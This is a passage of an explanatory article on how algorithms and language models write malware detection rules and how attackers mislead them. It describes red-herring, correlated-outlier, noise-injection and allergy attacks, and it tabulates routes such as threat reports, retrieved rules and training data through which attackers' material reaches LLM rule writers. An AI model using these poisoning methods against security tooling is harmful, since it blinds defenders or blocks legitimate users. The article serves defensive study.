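# Misleading language models that write detection rules: planted malware samples, decoy strings and false threat reports

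## How do algorithms and language models write detection rules?

A detection rule is a machine-readable test that security software runs against a file, network flow or logged event to flag or block whatever matches. A signature is a rule that matches content, such as a sequence of bytes or a domain name. Antivirus scanners, intrusion detection systems and the log-search platforms of corporate security teams depend on large collections of these rules. For a long time, specialists wrote them by hand after studying a new piece of malware or the traces of a break-in. Researchers then built algorithms that derived signatures from samples, including the network-worm signature generators of the early 2000s. More recently, developers have used language models to draft rules from malware, recorded traffic or written accounts of attacks.

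Both the older programs (classical generators) and the newer systems (rule writers) learn what an attack looks like from material that attackers largely supply. Whoever writes a piece of malware chooses most of its bytes, and so has some influence over any rule that a program derives from it. The amount of influence depends on what each system takes in and how it uses that material.

### What a rule looks like

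YARA rules test files. Mitra, Bazarov and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, give an example for a hacking tool named CoreHound. Without its descriptive fields it reads:

```
rule HackTool_MSIL_CoreHound {
  strings:
    $s1 = "1fff2aee" ascii nocase
  condition:
    uint16(0) == 0x5A4D and $s1
}
```

The condition requires that the file begin with the two bytes that open every Windows program and contain the listed string, which is the start of an identifier compiled into the tool. Conditions can be looser. The standard example in YARA's documentation flags a file that contains any of three strings.

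Suricata and Snort inspect network traffic, and their rule languages are close relatives. Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *RuleAutoPilot*, print a Suricata rule from Emerging Threats Open, a free public collection. Abridged, and with a plainer message, it looks like this:

```
alert dns $HOME_NET any -> any any (
  msg:"Lookup of a known malware domain";
  dns.query; content:"antivirus-update.top"; nocase; endswith;
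  sid:2029326; rev:2;)
```

A detection rule might raise an alert when a machine on the network looks up a domain that malware used to contact its operators. Such a domain is an indicator, meaning a concrete trace of an attack. File hashes and network addresses can also be indicators.

Sigma rules test logged events, most often the commands that a computer has run. Cai, Qiu and colleagues, in *From Texts to Rules* (2026), derive one from a report on intruders who removed part of Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus. With shorter labels, its core is:

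```
detection:
  shell:
    Image|endswith: ['\powershell.exe', '\pwsh.exe']
  action:
    CommandLine|contains: ['Uninstall-WindowsFeature', 'Remove-WindowsFeature']
  target:
    CommandLine|contains: 'Windows-Defender'
  condition: shell and action and target
```

The report mentioned only the first of the two removal commands. The second does the same thing under another name, so attackers could easily evade a rule that omitted it. A converter then translates the Sigma rule into the query language of whichever log platform the defender uses.

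A rule produces a false positive when it matches something harmless and a false negative when it fails to match an attack. Researchers usually report these errors using precision, the share of a rule's matches that are real attacks, and recall, the share of attacks that the rule matches. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

### A classical generator: Polygraph

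Newsome, Karp and Song designed *Polygraph* (2005) to detect polymorphic worms, self-spreading programs that re-encode themselves for each new victim. Earlier generators such as Honeycomb, Autograph and EarlyBird produced signatures made of one unbroken string. Those signatures miss a polymorphic worm if no single string in it is both distinctive and present in every copy.

But a worm cannot vary all of its content. To reach the faulty code in a server, it has to send the words the protocol requires, and to take control it usually has to overwrite a memory address with one of a few workable values. Newsome and colleagues surveyed more than fifteen vulnerabilities and found that nearly all of them required the attacker to keep some content constant. In an attack on the Apache web server, for instance, every working copy had to contain `GET`, `HTTP/1.1`, two `Host:` headers and part of a particular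 return address. Each fragment alone was too short or too common to serve as a signature, but the combination was rare.

Polygraph takes two pools of network flows as input, one suspicious and one innocuous (now called a benign corpus). A classifier sorts traffic into these pools. It might be a honeypot (a decoy machine that no legitimate user has reason to contact) or a detector of port scans. Newsome and colleagues did not specify its design, and they assumed that it would mistakenly put some harmless flows in the suspicious pool.

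The program next extracts tokens from the suspicious pool. A token is a contiguous sequence of bytes that occurs in at least a minimum number of samples. In the experiments, tokens had to be at least two bytes long and occur in at least three samples. Fragments of longer tokens do not count separately, so `TTP` becomes a token only if enough samples contain it outside `HTTP`. The program then drops the rest of each flow and uses the tokens to build one of three types of signature.

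A **conjunction** signature is a set of tokens, and a flow matches if it contains all of them in any order. In the simplest case, the program builds the signature from every token that appears in all the suspicious samples.

A **token-subsequence** signature also requires its tokens to appear in a set order. To find a good ordering, the program aligns samples two at a time, adding one point for each matching character and subtracting 0.8 for each gap. The strings `oxnxexzxtwox` and `ytwoyoynyeyz` share four scattered letters, o-n-e-z, and the three adjacent letters `two`. With the gap penalty, the scattered match scores 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the adjacent one scores 3, so the program chooses `two`. That is the better choice because the scattered pattern would appear in 54.8% of random thousand-byte strings, and the adjacent one in fewer than one in a million.

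A **Bayes** signature gives each token a score and adds up the scores of the tokens present in a flow. Let *t*ᵢ be the fraction of suspicious samples that contain token *i*, and *s*ᵢ its estimated frequency in harmless traffic. If worms and harmless flows start out equally likely, the signature matches a flow *x* when

$$\sum_{i \in x} \log \frac{t_i}{s_i} > \theta .$$

The program tests values of the threshold θ on both pools and picks the one that misses the fewest suspicious samples while keeping the false-positive rate on the benign corpus under a chosen limit. This type is less strict than the other two because no single token has to be present.

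Polygraph can keep tokens that are common in harmless traffic. A conjunction signature keeps `GET`, even though most web requests contain it, because the combination of tokens has to be rare, not each token. Polygraph uses the benign corpus to judge whole signatures. If the suspicious pool may hold several worms or stray harmless flows, the program starts with each flow as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose joint signature would match the fewest benign flows. It stops when every remaining merger would match too many. A Bayes signature also keeps common tokens but gives them almost no weight. In the Apache test, `GET` scored 0.0035 and the return-address bytes scored 3.15, against a threshold of 1.99.

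Newsome and colleagues measured false positives for the Apache attack on ten days of web traffic from a research laboratory, about 125,000 flows. None of the signatures missed a worm.

| Signature | What it matches | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | `HTTP/1.1` and a line ending | 92.5% |
| Conjunction | All the constant tokens, in any order | 0.0024% |
| Token subsequence | The constant tokens in a fixed order | 0.0008% |
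| Bayes | In effect, the return-address bytes alone | 0.008% |

The program needed at least three samples of the worm to produce a working signature. With only two, it picked up tokens that the pair shared by chance, and the resulting signature missed every other copy. When the pool contained five worm flows and fifty harmless ones, the clustering still isolated the worm. The Bayes signature worked until harmless flows passed 80% of the pool, then failed completely because Newsome and colleagues had set the program to ignore any token found in less than a fifth of the samples.

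### yarGen and the strings in malware files

The same comparison with harmless material works for files. Florian Roth's yarGen, a widely known generator of YARA rules, starts from the readable strings inside malware. Many of those are useless. Nextron Systems' *How to Write Simple but Sound Yara Rules* (2015) gives the example of `NT LM 0.12`, an odd-looking string from a malware sample. An analyst cannot tell by looking at it whether legitimate programs contain it too. Roth therefore shipped the tool with a large database of strings from benign software, including Windows system files. His documentation, *yarGen* (2020), describes the principle as removing every string that also occurs in the database. By default, however, the tool keeps such strings with a very low score unless the user excludes them, according to RangeForce's *Diving into YarGen* (2020). It then writes up to twenty of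 the highest-scoring strings into each rule. Roth warns in the documentation that a person still has to rework the output. Part of that work is deciding how to combine the strings. Nextron Systems' *Handle Very Specific Strings Differently* recommends a condition that accepts either one very specific string, such as a payload address, or several moderately specific strings together with many common ones.

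Like Polygraph, yarGen does not account for what a string is for. A string scores well if it appears in the malware but not in the database, even if the malware's author added it arbitrarily and it plays no part in the attack.

### A language-model rule writer, step by step

A rule writer is a language model together with its tools and prompts. The systems researchers have described since 2025 differ mostly in their inputs, and their later steps are similar.

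Systems that write detection rules differ in the input they use. FALCON takes a threat report, a written account of an attack or attacker, in a semi-structured form that gives the threat's name, category, indicators and observed behaviour. RuleLLM, which Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) present in *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model*, works from malicious packages in public code repositories. It groups similar code fragments from different packages, then reads each package's metadata (name, version, description, dependencies) and source code. RuleAutoPilot uses a recording of the traffic that malware produces when it runs in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) lists RuleXploit, which uses exploit code, GRIDAI, which uses web requests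 that carried an attack, and RuleForge, which uses templates from a vulnerability scanner.

The type of input limits the type of rule that can be written from it. Cai and colleagues checked 1,239 public YARA rules against the corresponding reports and found that the report contained all the necessary detail for only two of them. Reports rarely quote the contents of a file, but more than 94% of those in the study contained complete commands, so the group chose to generate Sigma rules.

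Raw samples need filtering first, because a malware recording may hold hundreds of flows, most of them background traffic such as update checks and clock synchronisation. Rehman and colleagues ran 981 benign programs, collected the domains, addresses and other recurring traits of their traffic, and used these to filter the malware recordings. The filter removed 88.8% of the background flows and 2.0% of the relevant ones, and the median recording shrank from 65 flows to 12. It serves a similar purpose to Roth's string database, except that a language model makes the final selection from what is left.

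**Retrieval.** Many systems then fetch reference material. FALCON searches the defender's existing rules for ones that resemble the report, so the model can update an old rule if that is enough. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Microsoft, gives the model more tools: a library of threat reports, a database of Sigma rules, the public MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, and a query engine for logs from staged attacks mixed with ordinary activity.

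**Drafting.** The model writes a candidate rule from the input, the retrieved material and a prompt with instructions and examples. RuleLLM's prompt includes several similar fragments, so that the rule doesn't depend on a quirk of one file, and instructs the model to compare them with attack patterns it learned in training. A second prompt instructs the model to check the draft against its written analysis and merge overlapping rules. In RuleAutoPilot, the model writes a rule only when a flow has a distinctive field, such as a domain, or when several flows together form a pattern, such as repeated connections at a steady rate.

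The main difference between language models and the classical generators is that a language model can at least try to judge what a token does. Polygraph could establish that two tokens occurred in every sample, but it could not tell that one launched the attack and the other was padding.

**Checks and revision.** Drafts often fail to load, so every system checks syntax first. RuleLLM compiles each rule, returns any error message to the model and allows it five attempts to fix the rule. FALCON has two further automatic checks. One uses a small model, trained on matched pairs of reports and rules, to score how closely the rule matches the report, and a language model turns the score into comments. The other looks for slow or redundant logic. During these checks, the CoreHound rule went from matching only eight characters of the identifier to matching all of it, in either of two text encodings,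 and its test of the file header became stricter.

RuleAutoPilot goes further by running each candidate rule, since a rule can match a report without detecting the attack. The rule has to load in Suricata, fire on the recording it came from, and not fire on a collection of benign traffic. If it fails, the system gives the model the details of the failure. For a false positive, these are the harmless flows that triggered the rule and the malicious flows it was meant to catch. The system discards the rule after three unsuccessful repairs.

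The designs differ on human review before deployment. In FALCON, a human analyst reviews each rule before it goes live and can send it back. Zhang and colleagues present RuleLLM's output as ready to deploy, and Rehman and colleagues explicitly aim for a process with no analyst.

Chakraborty and colleagues outline a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to detect abuse of `at`, a Linux command that schedules jobs. The model looked up the technique in the ATT&CK catalogue, found a relevant report and an existing Sigma rule, refined its query against the logs over several rounds, and submitted a result after eleven steps. One of the alternative conditions in the final query matched every use of the command, legitimate or not, and the query's F1 score was only 0.35.

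### Performance without an attacker

The published scores measure different things, and it would be a mistake to rank the systems by them.

RuleAutoPilot has the most demanding test. Rehman and colleagues ran it on 1,296 recordings from 192 malware families and compared its alerts, flow by flow, with those of the expert-written rules in Emerging Threats Open. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, the F1 score was 0.443 without any checks and 0.539 with all of them. Replay against the malware accounted for most of the gain. Replay against benign traffic barely changed the score, but it cut the false-positive rate on benign recordings from 0.128% to 0.006%. A stronger model also helped. On a subset of 200 recordings, RuleAutoPilot scored 0.656 with Claude Opus 5 and 0.524 with gpt-oss-120b. The same Claude model working inside Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 0.623 but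 raised alerts on eleven times as many flows as the expert rules did, compared with one and a half times as many for RuleAutoPilot.

These scores probably understate the quality of the rules somewhat, because a sound rule counts as wrong if it relies on a different trait from the expert's. A separate test checked whether the rules worked only on the samples they were written from. On other samples of the same malware family, rules from gpt-oss-120b scored 0.67 and the experts' rules 0.75, so most of what the model had picked out was common to the family. Encryption lowered the score more, from 0.614 on mostly unencrypted recordings to 0.355 on mostly encrypted ones, where little remains to match except server names.

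RuleLLM's headline figures look better, with a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 91.8% using GPT-4o on a collection of 1,633 malicious and 500 legitimate packages. The model on its own reached 62.9% and 56.8%, and the compile-and-repair loop alone made up most of the difference. But malicious packages outnumber legitimate ones by more than three to one in this collection, which inflates the precision. If RuleLLM's precision and recall describe the whole collection, as the reported accuracy of 81.4% suggests, the rules flagged about 260 of the 500 legitimate packages, too many for a repository to block uploads based on them. Results on variants were more encouraging: Zhang and colleagues wrote rules from two packages in each group of similar ones, and those rules caught 90% of the rest.

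Three security experts rated FALCON's rules for 120 test cases, and the average rating was 95%. But Mitra and colleagues produced the threat reports for these cases from existing rules, so each report described a threat for which a good rule already existed and was likely to include the details that such a rule needs. Cai and colleagues seldom found those details in real reports, at least for YARA, so the 95% is better evidence of how well FALCON translates from one format to another than of how well it works on reports as analysts write them. Cai and colleagues have some evidence from outside the laboratory for their own system, SIGMERGE. The maintainers of the official Sigma repository accepted four of its rules.

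Chakraborty and colleagues tested sixteen model configurations, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.637 out of 1. The quality of the finished rule makes up 65% of the score, and the steps towards it make up the rest. Across all models, the average score was 0.585 for tasks on Linux machines and 0.282 for multi-stage attacks on cloud services. Removing the tools for finding and reading threat reports lowered the scores of the five best models by 0.08 to 0.15. Part of that drop occurred because the score includes points for finding the right report, but the quality of the finished rules also fell, by 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which shows that the models make some use of what they read.

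### Where an attacker's material gets in

All of these results assume that nobody is trying to mislead the system, and several of the developers state this assumption. Rehman and colleagues exclude attackers who study RuleAutoPilot and shape traffic to evade its rules. Mitra and colleagues assume that a report always records the threat accurately, and Cai and colleagues assume that attackers cannot tamper with reports. Newsome and colleagues, by contrast, devote a section of their paper to attacks on their own design.

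The table lists the routes by which each kind of system is designed to take in outside material. An entry does not mean that an attack by that route works.

| Material | Classical generator | Language-model rule writer |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and attack traffic | Worm flows (Polygraph); strings in malware files (yarGen) | Package code and metadata (RuleLLM); sandbox traffic (RuleAutoPilot); attack requests (GRIDAI) |
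| Harmless-looking traffic | Flows that the classifier wrongly puts in the suspicious pool | Background flows that pass the filter |
| Benign corpus | Live traffic at the monitoring point (Polygraph) | Benign programs and recordings, if an attacker can get material into the collection |
| Logs | None | Commands and events that the model queries while drafting (CTI-REALM) |
| Written accounts and exploit code | None | Threat reports (FALCON, SIGMERGE, CTI-REALM); exploit code (RuleXploit) |
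| Reference material | None | Existing rules and guidance that the system retrieves |
| Model training data | None | Public text and code; examples for fine-tuning |

An attacker can use any of these routes to pursue one of two goals. The first is to make rules miss an attack (a false negative). The attacker might plant a red herring, a feature that the attack does not need, and drop it from later versions once rules depend on it. The second is to make rules block harmless activity. In an allergy attack, the attacker induces the defender to create a rule that matches legitimate files or traffic, which the defender's own software then blocks.

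## How did attackers make classical generators miss attacks?

In 2006 two groups of researchers showed how a worm's author could stop Polygraph from producing a working signature. Nobody had yet widely deployed such a generator, so the evidence comes from calculations, simulations and tests with modified exploit code.

Newsome, Karp and Song, who had designed Polygraph, showed how to defeat it in *Paragraph* (2006). They gave the defender advantages that a real one would lack, assuming that every flow in the suspicious pool was a worm and that the generator kept every sample it had ever collected. The attacker controlled only the worm's contents, but could still defeat two of Polygraph's three signature types for a long time and the third indefinitely. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) also let the attacker send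 fake flows.

### Dropping red herrings one at a time

A worm's author can add a token to a conjunction signature by putting it in every copy of the worm. In the dropped red herring attack, the author first plants several such tokens, called red herrings. Once the defender has deployed a signature, the author leaves one red herring out of all new copies. The signature requires that token, so it misses every new copy. Polygraph can correct the signature only after it collects a copy without the token. When the defender deploys the corrected signature, the author drops another red herring, and repeats this until none are left.

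Testing the signature on the pool would not reveal the problem, because each version matches all the samples collected so far and almost no harmless traffic. Token-subsequence signatures have the same weakness because they also require every token.

The attacker has to find out when a new signature has gone live, because dropping a token too early wastes it. Dropping it late does almost no harm to the attack. Slow updates also help the attacker, because each red herring gives them at least the time that the defender needs to generate and distribute one signature.

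Newsome and colleagues estimated the damage with a model in which a worm scans the internet at random for a million vulnerable hosts. The defender monitors 1,000 addresses and distributes each new signature instantly. While the current signature is useless, the worm infects about a thousandth of the remaining vulnerable hosts for each new sample the defender receives. If the worm carries no red herrings and the generator needs five samples, the worm infects 4,990 hosts, or 0.5%. If it carries 400 red herrings and drops them one by one, it infects 330,000, or 33%. By the same arithmetic, monitoring 10,000 addresses would reduce this to about 4%. However, no real defender can update every network instantly, and delays would increase the number of infections.

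### Leaving red herrings to chance

In the randomized version of the attack, the worm's author does not need to watch the defender. Every copy of the worm includes each of *a* red-herring tokens independently with probability *p*. The first *n* samples will share some of these tokens by chance, and the generator will treat the shared tokens as part of the worm. Any later copy that lacks even one of them escapes detection.

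A given red herring appears in all *n* samples with probability *p*ⁿ, and a new copy lacks it with probability 1 − *p*. It therefore lets the new copy escape with probability *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*). The signature catches the copy only if none of the *a* red herrings does so:

$$P(\text{match}) = \left(1 - p^n(1-p)\right)^a$$

With 100 red herrings and *p* = 0.9, about 35 remain in the signature after 10 samples, and a new copy matches all of them only 2.9% of the time. After 50 samples, each red herring has only a 0.5% chance of having appeared in every sample, and the signature catches 95% of new copies. Newsome and colleagues used a slightly simpler formula, based on the expected number of retained tokens, which gives nearly the same results.

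An attacker who expects the defender to collect more samples can choose a higher *p*. The table shows what share of new copies the signature catches, again with 100 red herrings.

| Samples collected | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 19% |
| 20 | 29% | 26% |
| 50 | 95% | 48% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 97% |

Raising *p* keeps more red herrings in the signature, but it also makes each new copy more likely to contain them. The attacker's best value is close to *e*^(−1/*n*), where *n* is the number of samples the defender has, so the attacker has to guess what *n* will be when it matters most.

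More samples help against this attack because each one may lack a red herring, and a red herring missing from even one sample is removed from the signature for good. They do not help in the same way against an author who drops red herrings deliberately. Every copy sent before the first drop contains all the red herrings, so the generator can learn no more about which tokens are dispensable from a thousand of those copies than from ten. A copy sent after a drop exposes only a red herring that the author has already stopped using.

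The randomized attack is the only attack in *Paragraph* that Newsome and colleagues tested on real exploit code. They used an exploit for the ATPhttpd web server that already needed 800 bytes of padding to overflow a buffer, and turned the padding into 400 two-byte red herrings. They then generated signatures from varying numbers of copies and tested each signature on 1,000 new copies. The miss rates agreed with their formula. With *p* = 0.995, a signature generated from 100 copies still missed 70% of new ones. In the model of the spreading worm, the worm infected 305,000 hosts with *p* = 0.999, nearly as many as the dropped version did.

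Polygraph's clustering does not help. Suppose one cluster of worm copies shares red herrings 1, 2 and 3, and another shares 2, 3 and 4. A single signature for all the copies would require only 2 and 3. The two separate signatures catch a new copy only if it has 2, 3 and either 1 or 4, so they miss more copies than the single signature would.

The same error can occur without a deliberate attack. In *Hamsa* (2006), Li, Sanghi and colleagues tested a successor to Polygraph on worms made with existing obfuscation tools, some of which pad their output with pieces of English words. In one case, 95% of the copies contained the letters `ER`. With only 10 to 50 samples, the generator could mistake those letters for a fixed part of the worm, and its signature would then miss the other 5% of copies. They recommended collecting about 100 samples of an unknown worm, which would have fixed this case but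 not the ATPhttpd one.

### Correlated outliers

Red herrings do not work against Bayes signatures, which require no particular token. A red herring that never occurs in harmless traffic raises the worm's score but not the scores of harmless flows. Polygraph sets the threshold by its false positives on the benign corpus, so the red herring does not change the threshold, and a worm that later drops the red herring still exceeds it. Newsome and colleagues chose this method partly because red herrings would have raised a threshold set just below the lowest-scoring worm sample, and the attack would have worked.

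The correlated outlier attack uses tokens that always occur together in harmless traffic. An attacker might pick a kind of request that makes up about 5% of traffic and contains several tokens rarely found in other requests. Each copy of the worm carries a random selection of these tokens, while the harmless requests contain all of them and can therefore score higher than the worm.

If the worm's author picks ten such tokens, each found in 5% of harmless flows, and puts three of them in each copy, each token occurs in 30% of the worm samples. That is six times its rate in harmless traffic, so it scores log₁₀ 6, or 0.78. If the worm's real tokens together occur in 0.008% of harmless flows, as the return-address bytes did in Polygraph's Apache test, they are 12,500 times as common in the worm samples and score 4.1.

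- A worm copy scores 4.1 for its real tokens and 2.3 for the three planted ones, a total of 6.4.
- A harmless request with all ten planted tokens scores 7.8.

Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks 5% of harmless traffic. If the defender's limit on false positives is lower than that, Polygraph sets the threshold above 7.8 and misses every copy. More samples don't help, because the score depends on how frequent the tokens are, not on the size of the pool. The Bayes signature fails because it counts the ten tokens as independent evidence, although they appear together in harmless traffic.

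More generally, let each copy carry a fraction β of the *a* planted tokens. Let *s* be the frequency of each planted token in harmless traffic, and *w* the frequency of the worm's real tokens. The attack works if *s* is less than β and

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{s}\right)^{(1-\beta)a} \ge \frac{1}{w}.$$

The attacker controls *a* and β but has to estimate *s* for a benign corpus that only the defender can see. The estimate can be rough. In the example above, any *s* up to about 8% satisfies the condition. Newsome and colleagues calculated this margin for a range of settings but did not try the attack on a working exploit.

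### Poisoning the two pools

The attack is easier if the attacker can also get fake flows into the suspicious pool. These flows contain all ten planted tokens and none of the worm's real ones. If they make up half the pool, each planted token occurs in 65% of it instead of 30%, while the real tokens occur in only half. In the example, the harmless requests' lead over the worm grows from 1.4 points to 4.0, so the attacker can misjudge the benign corpus by much more and still succeed.

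Attackers can also poison the benign corpus. The obvious way is to send harmless flows that contain the worm's real tokens, so that any accurate signature appears to have a high false-positive rate. Polygraph defended against this by using traffic recorded some time earlier, before an attacker could have known what the exploit would look like. Newsome and colleagues found a way round their own defence. A patient attacker can choose tokens before having any exploit, send them past the monitoring point for long enough to get them into the corpus, and use them later in a correlated outlier attack. Choosing tokens that never occur in normal traffic gives the attacker a better idea of how frequent they are in the corpus.

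Li and colleagues suggested choosing the recording periods partly at random. That makes it harder to poison the corpus with a short burst of traffic, but an attacker who sends the tokens steadily does not need to know when the defender will record. Neither group measured how much traffic this would take.

### Noise injection

Perdisci and colleagues designed a worm that poisons the suspicious pool as it spreads. Whenever it attacks a host, it also sends that host one or more fake flows, which resemble the worm but cannot infect anything.

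The fake flows enter the pool because the usual classifiers judge a flow by where it came from or how it looks. A honeypot treats everything it receives as suspicious. A port-scan detector does the same with everything from a scanning machine, and the worm and its fakes come from the same machine. Some classifiers look for unusual byte frequencies, but the fake can have almost the same frequencies as the worm. Perdisci and colleagues also considered a double honeypot network, which ignores incoming flows and records only what an infected decoy machine sends out. It records the fakes too, because the decoy sends them out along with the worm.

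The worm builds a fake flow by copying itself and shuffling the bytes, leaving the protocol's keywords in place. It then restores a few short strings from the random-looking part of that copy, adds text common in ordinary traffic, and removes anything the exploit needs. The restored strings mislead the conjunction and token-subsequence signatures, and the common text misleads the Bayes signature.

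**Conjunction and token-subsequence signatures.** Two copies of the worm share protocol words and, in the exploit that Perdisci and colleagues used, two bytes of a return address. A copy and its own fake share the protocol words and two random five-byte strings, which are usually rarer. Polygraph's clustering merges the flows with the rarest shared tokens first, so it tends to pair each copy with its fake and build a signature from strings that no other copy contains. The clustering stops there because merging two of these pairs would leave little except protocol words, which match too much harmless traffic. Sometimes two copies share an extra string by chance, and Polygraph then pairs them correctly.

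**Bayes signatures.** Polygraph uses only tokens that appear in at least 20% of samples, so five fakes for each copy of the worm would exclude the real tokens. Perdisci and colleagues found a method that needs fewer fakes, similar to the correlated outlier attack. They took text such as `Firefox/0.10.1`, which appeared in 12.2% of the web requests they sampled, and cut it into overlapping nine-character pieces. Polygraph scores each piece as a separate token, so it adds the score six times for a harmless request from that browser. With two such texts and one fake per copy, the highest threshold that caught the worm also flagged 11.74% of the benign corpus. At the next higher threshold, the signature missed every copy.

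Polygraph's code was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues reimplemented it from the published description. Its benign corpus held about 100,000 web requests. They ran the whole attack 45 times with one pair of common texts and 20 times with another, each time with five copies of the worm in the pool. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, with the result for the 45 runs first.

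| Signature type | One fake per copy | Two fakes per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3%; 65% | 88.9%; 95% |
| Token subsequence | 60.0%; 40% | 73.3%; 90% |
| Bayes | 100%; 90% | 100%; 100% |
| All three in the same run | 44.4%; 20% | 62.2%; 85% |

In the rows for conjunction and token-subsequence signatures, success means that no signature matched the worm. For Bayes signatures, it means that the signature caught the worm but also flagged more than 1% of the benign corpus, which is too many false positives for a defender to use it for blocking.

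Perdisci and colleagues concluded that one fake per copy, which makes half the pool noise, is enough to prevent Polygraph from working reliably. That conclusion is fair for any single signature type, with the partial exception of token subsequences. But a defender who generated all three types would still have had at least one good signature in most runs. It took two fakes per copy, which made two-thirds of the pool noise, to defeat all three types most of the time. In Polygraph's original tests, the Bayes signature had withstood a higher share of noise, with ordinary misclassified traffic making up 80% of the pool.

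The defender would also have to work out which signature was the good one. Testing on the benign corpus would expose the bad Bayes signature, but not a conjunction signature made of random strings, because those strings match almost nothing harmless. Perdisci and colleagues proposed adding red herrings to the worm as well, so that any good conjunction or token-subsequence signature Polygraph did find would soon stop working.

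### Repairs and new attacks

Perdisci and colleagues considered two changes to the Bayes signature. A defender could filter out flows that contain the common texts, but the group had found about 300 candidates, and a worm could switch between them every few minutes. Filtering out all of them might also remove tokens that a good signature needs. The program could instead count each byte of a flow towards only one token, so overlapping pieces no longer inflate the score. The attacker could respond with several texts cut into pieces that do not overlap, though the false-positive rate would probably be lower.

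A more thorough remedy is to keep fake flows out of the pool. Newsome and colleagues pointed to dynamic taint analysis, which runs the vulnerable program and tracks whether data from the network takes control of it. A fake flow exploits nothing, so this check would exclude it. Perdisci and colleagues objected that such monitors were largely limited to particular applications and did not work against worms that attack the operating system. Even a perfect monitor would not stop red herrings and correlated outliers, which need no fake flows because they are carried in real copies of the worm.

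Hamsa changed how the generator chooses tokens. It adds one token at a time, each time picking the one that covers the most suspicious flows while keeping benign matches under a preset limit. It stops when the signature is specific enough, so it leaves out most red herrings. Newsome and colleagues tried the randomized attack on it with 400 red herrings and *p* = 0.995. After 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of new copies, while Polygraph missed 70%. Attackers also find it harder to evade Hamsa by dropping red herrings, because they cannot easily predict which ones it has used. But an attacker who can add fake flows can influence that choice by making some red herrings more common in the pool than others. Li and colleagues also describe a final step that adds every token shared by all the flows a signature matches. As described, this step would put a red herring present in every copy back into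 the signature.

Hamsa's signatures are mathematically guaranteed to miss at most a certain share of the worm flows in the pool, provided the worm's real tokens are rare enough in normal traffic. For one plausible set of limits, the maximum is 1.84% when 5% of the pool is noise and 8.75% when 20% is. But the guarantee covers only copies already in the pool, as Newsome and colleagues noted, and red herrings work by making later copies different. The guarantee also assumes that the noise resembles ordinary traffic, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that Perdisci's fake flows could violate that assumption.

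*LISABETH* (Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that defeated Hamsa. The worm sends real copies of itself that contain both real and planted tokens, along with fake flows that contain only planted ones. The planted tokens then appear in more of the pool's flows than the real tokens do. The attacker also staggers them across the fake flows, so that at each step the token with the best coverage is another planted one. In a test with 20 planted tokens, Hamsa produced a single signature made entirely of them, and it missed every new copy without those tokens. Hamsa also discarded the worm flows it had already analysed, so running it again did not help.

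LISABETH, the replacement that Cavallaro and colleagues proposed, keeps every combination of tokens that covers enough of the suspicious pool and matches few enough benign flows, instead of choosing one token at each step. Planted tokens still produce useless signatures, but at least one signature should contain only real tokens. This held in their test of the attack on Hamsa, with an average false-positive rate of about 0.1%. They argue that it holds for every attack on the suspicious pool, but their argument assumes that the worm has real tokens that are both constant and distinctive. They also proposed limiting how many flows the generator accepts from any one address, which would force infected machines to coordinate their planted tokens. They switched this filter off for the test, and an attacker can bypass such filters where the protocol allows forged addresses. Copies of Perdisci's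 worm could already coordinate by using the clock to choose their common text.

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) studied the limits of pattern extraction in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*. Other researchers changed what a signature describes. Newsome and colleagues had recommended monitoring a vulnerable server as the worm takes it over, to find out which parts of the flow make the exploit work. A red herring has no effect on the server, so it would not appear in the signature. However, the defender must run the vulnerable software, which is harder to deploy than a monitor on a network gateway.

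Two later systems tried to provide some of the same protection using network traffic alone. *Network-based and Attack-resilient Length Signature Generation for Zero-day Polymorphic Worms* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2007) based signatures on the length of a protocol field. To overflow a buffer, a worm must send a field longer than the buffer, whatever other tokens it carries. The method works only for buffer overflows, though these made up most vulnerabilities at the time.

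*SAS*, by Kong, Jhi and colleagues, keeps only the bytes that could form meaningful machine instructions and models how the worm's decryption code is put together. They repeated Perdisci's noise injection with 400 worm copies and 400 fakes. Polygraph and Hamsa each missed more than 20% of attacks, while the noise had no effect on SAS. But the fakes were designed to mislead programs that compare bytes, and they contained little that looked like working code. Kong and colleagues did not test fakes that looked like working code. They acknowledged that an attacker could evade SAS with heavier obfuscation or a second layer of encryption.

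## How did attackers make defenders block harmless activity?

An allergy attack makes a signature generator produce signatures that block legitimate traffic, whereas the attacks on Polygraph led to signatures that missed the worm. Chung and Mok named the attack and tried it on a working generator in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (2006). The attacker has to send packets that the generator will treat as suspicious and from which it will derive the signature the attacker wants.

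### From a fake scan to a blocked web page

Chung and Mok chose Autograph, one of the single-string generators that preceded Polygraph, because it was one of the few they could obtain. Autograph monitors connections into a network for scanners, which are machines that repeatedly try to reach addresses that do not answer. Once a machine has failed often enough, Autograph adds the contents of that machine's successful connections to the suspicious pool. It then splits those flows into blocks at points determined by the bytes themselves, so the same text yields the same blocks wherever it appears. Blocks that many flows share become signatures, and the filter at the network's edge drops any traffic that contains a signature and goes to the same port.

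An attack on a web page takes four steps:

1. The attacker's machines send connection requests that are bound to fail, until Autograph counts the machines as scanners.
2. The same machines connect to a web server in the network and repeatedly send the request that a browser would send for the page.
3. Autograph finds the same blocks in many suspicious flows and turns them into signatures.
4. The filter drops the request when anyone else sends it.

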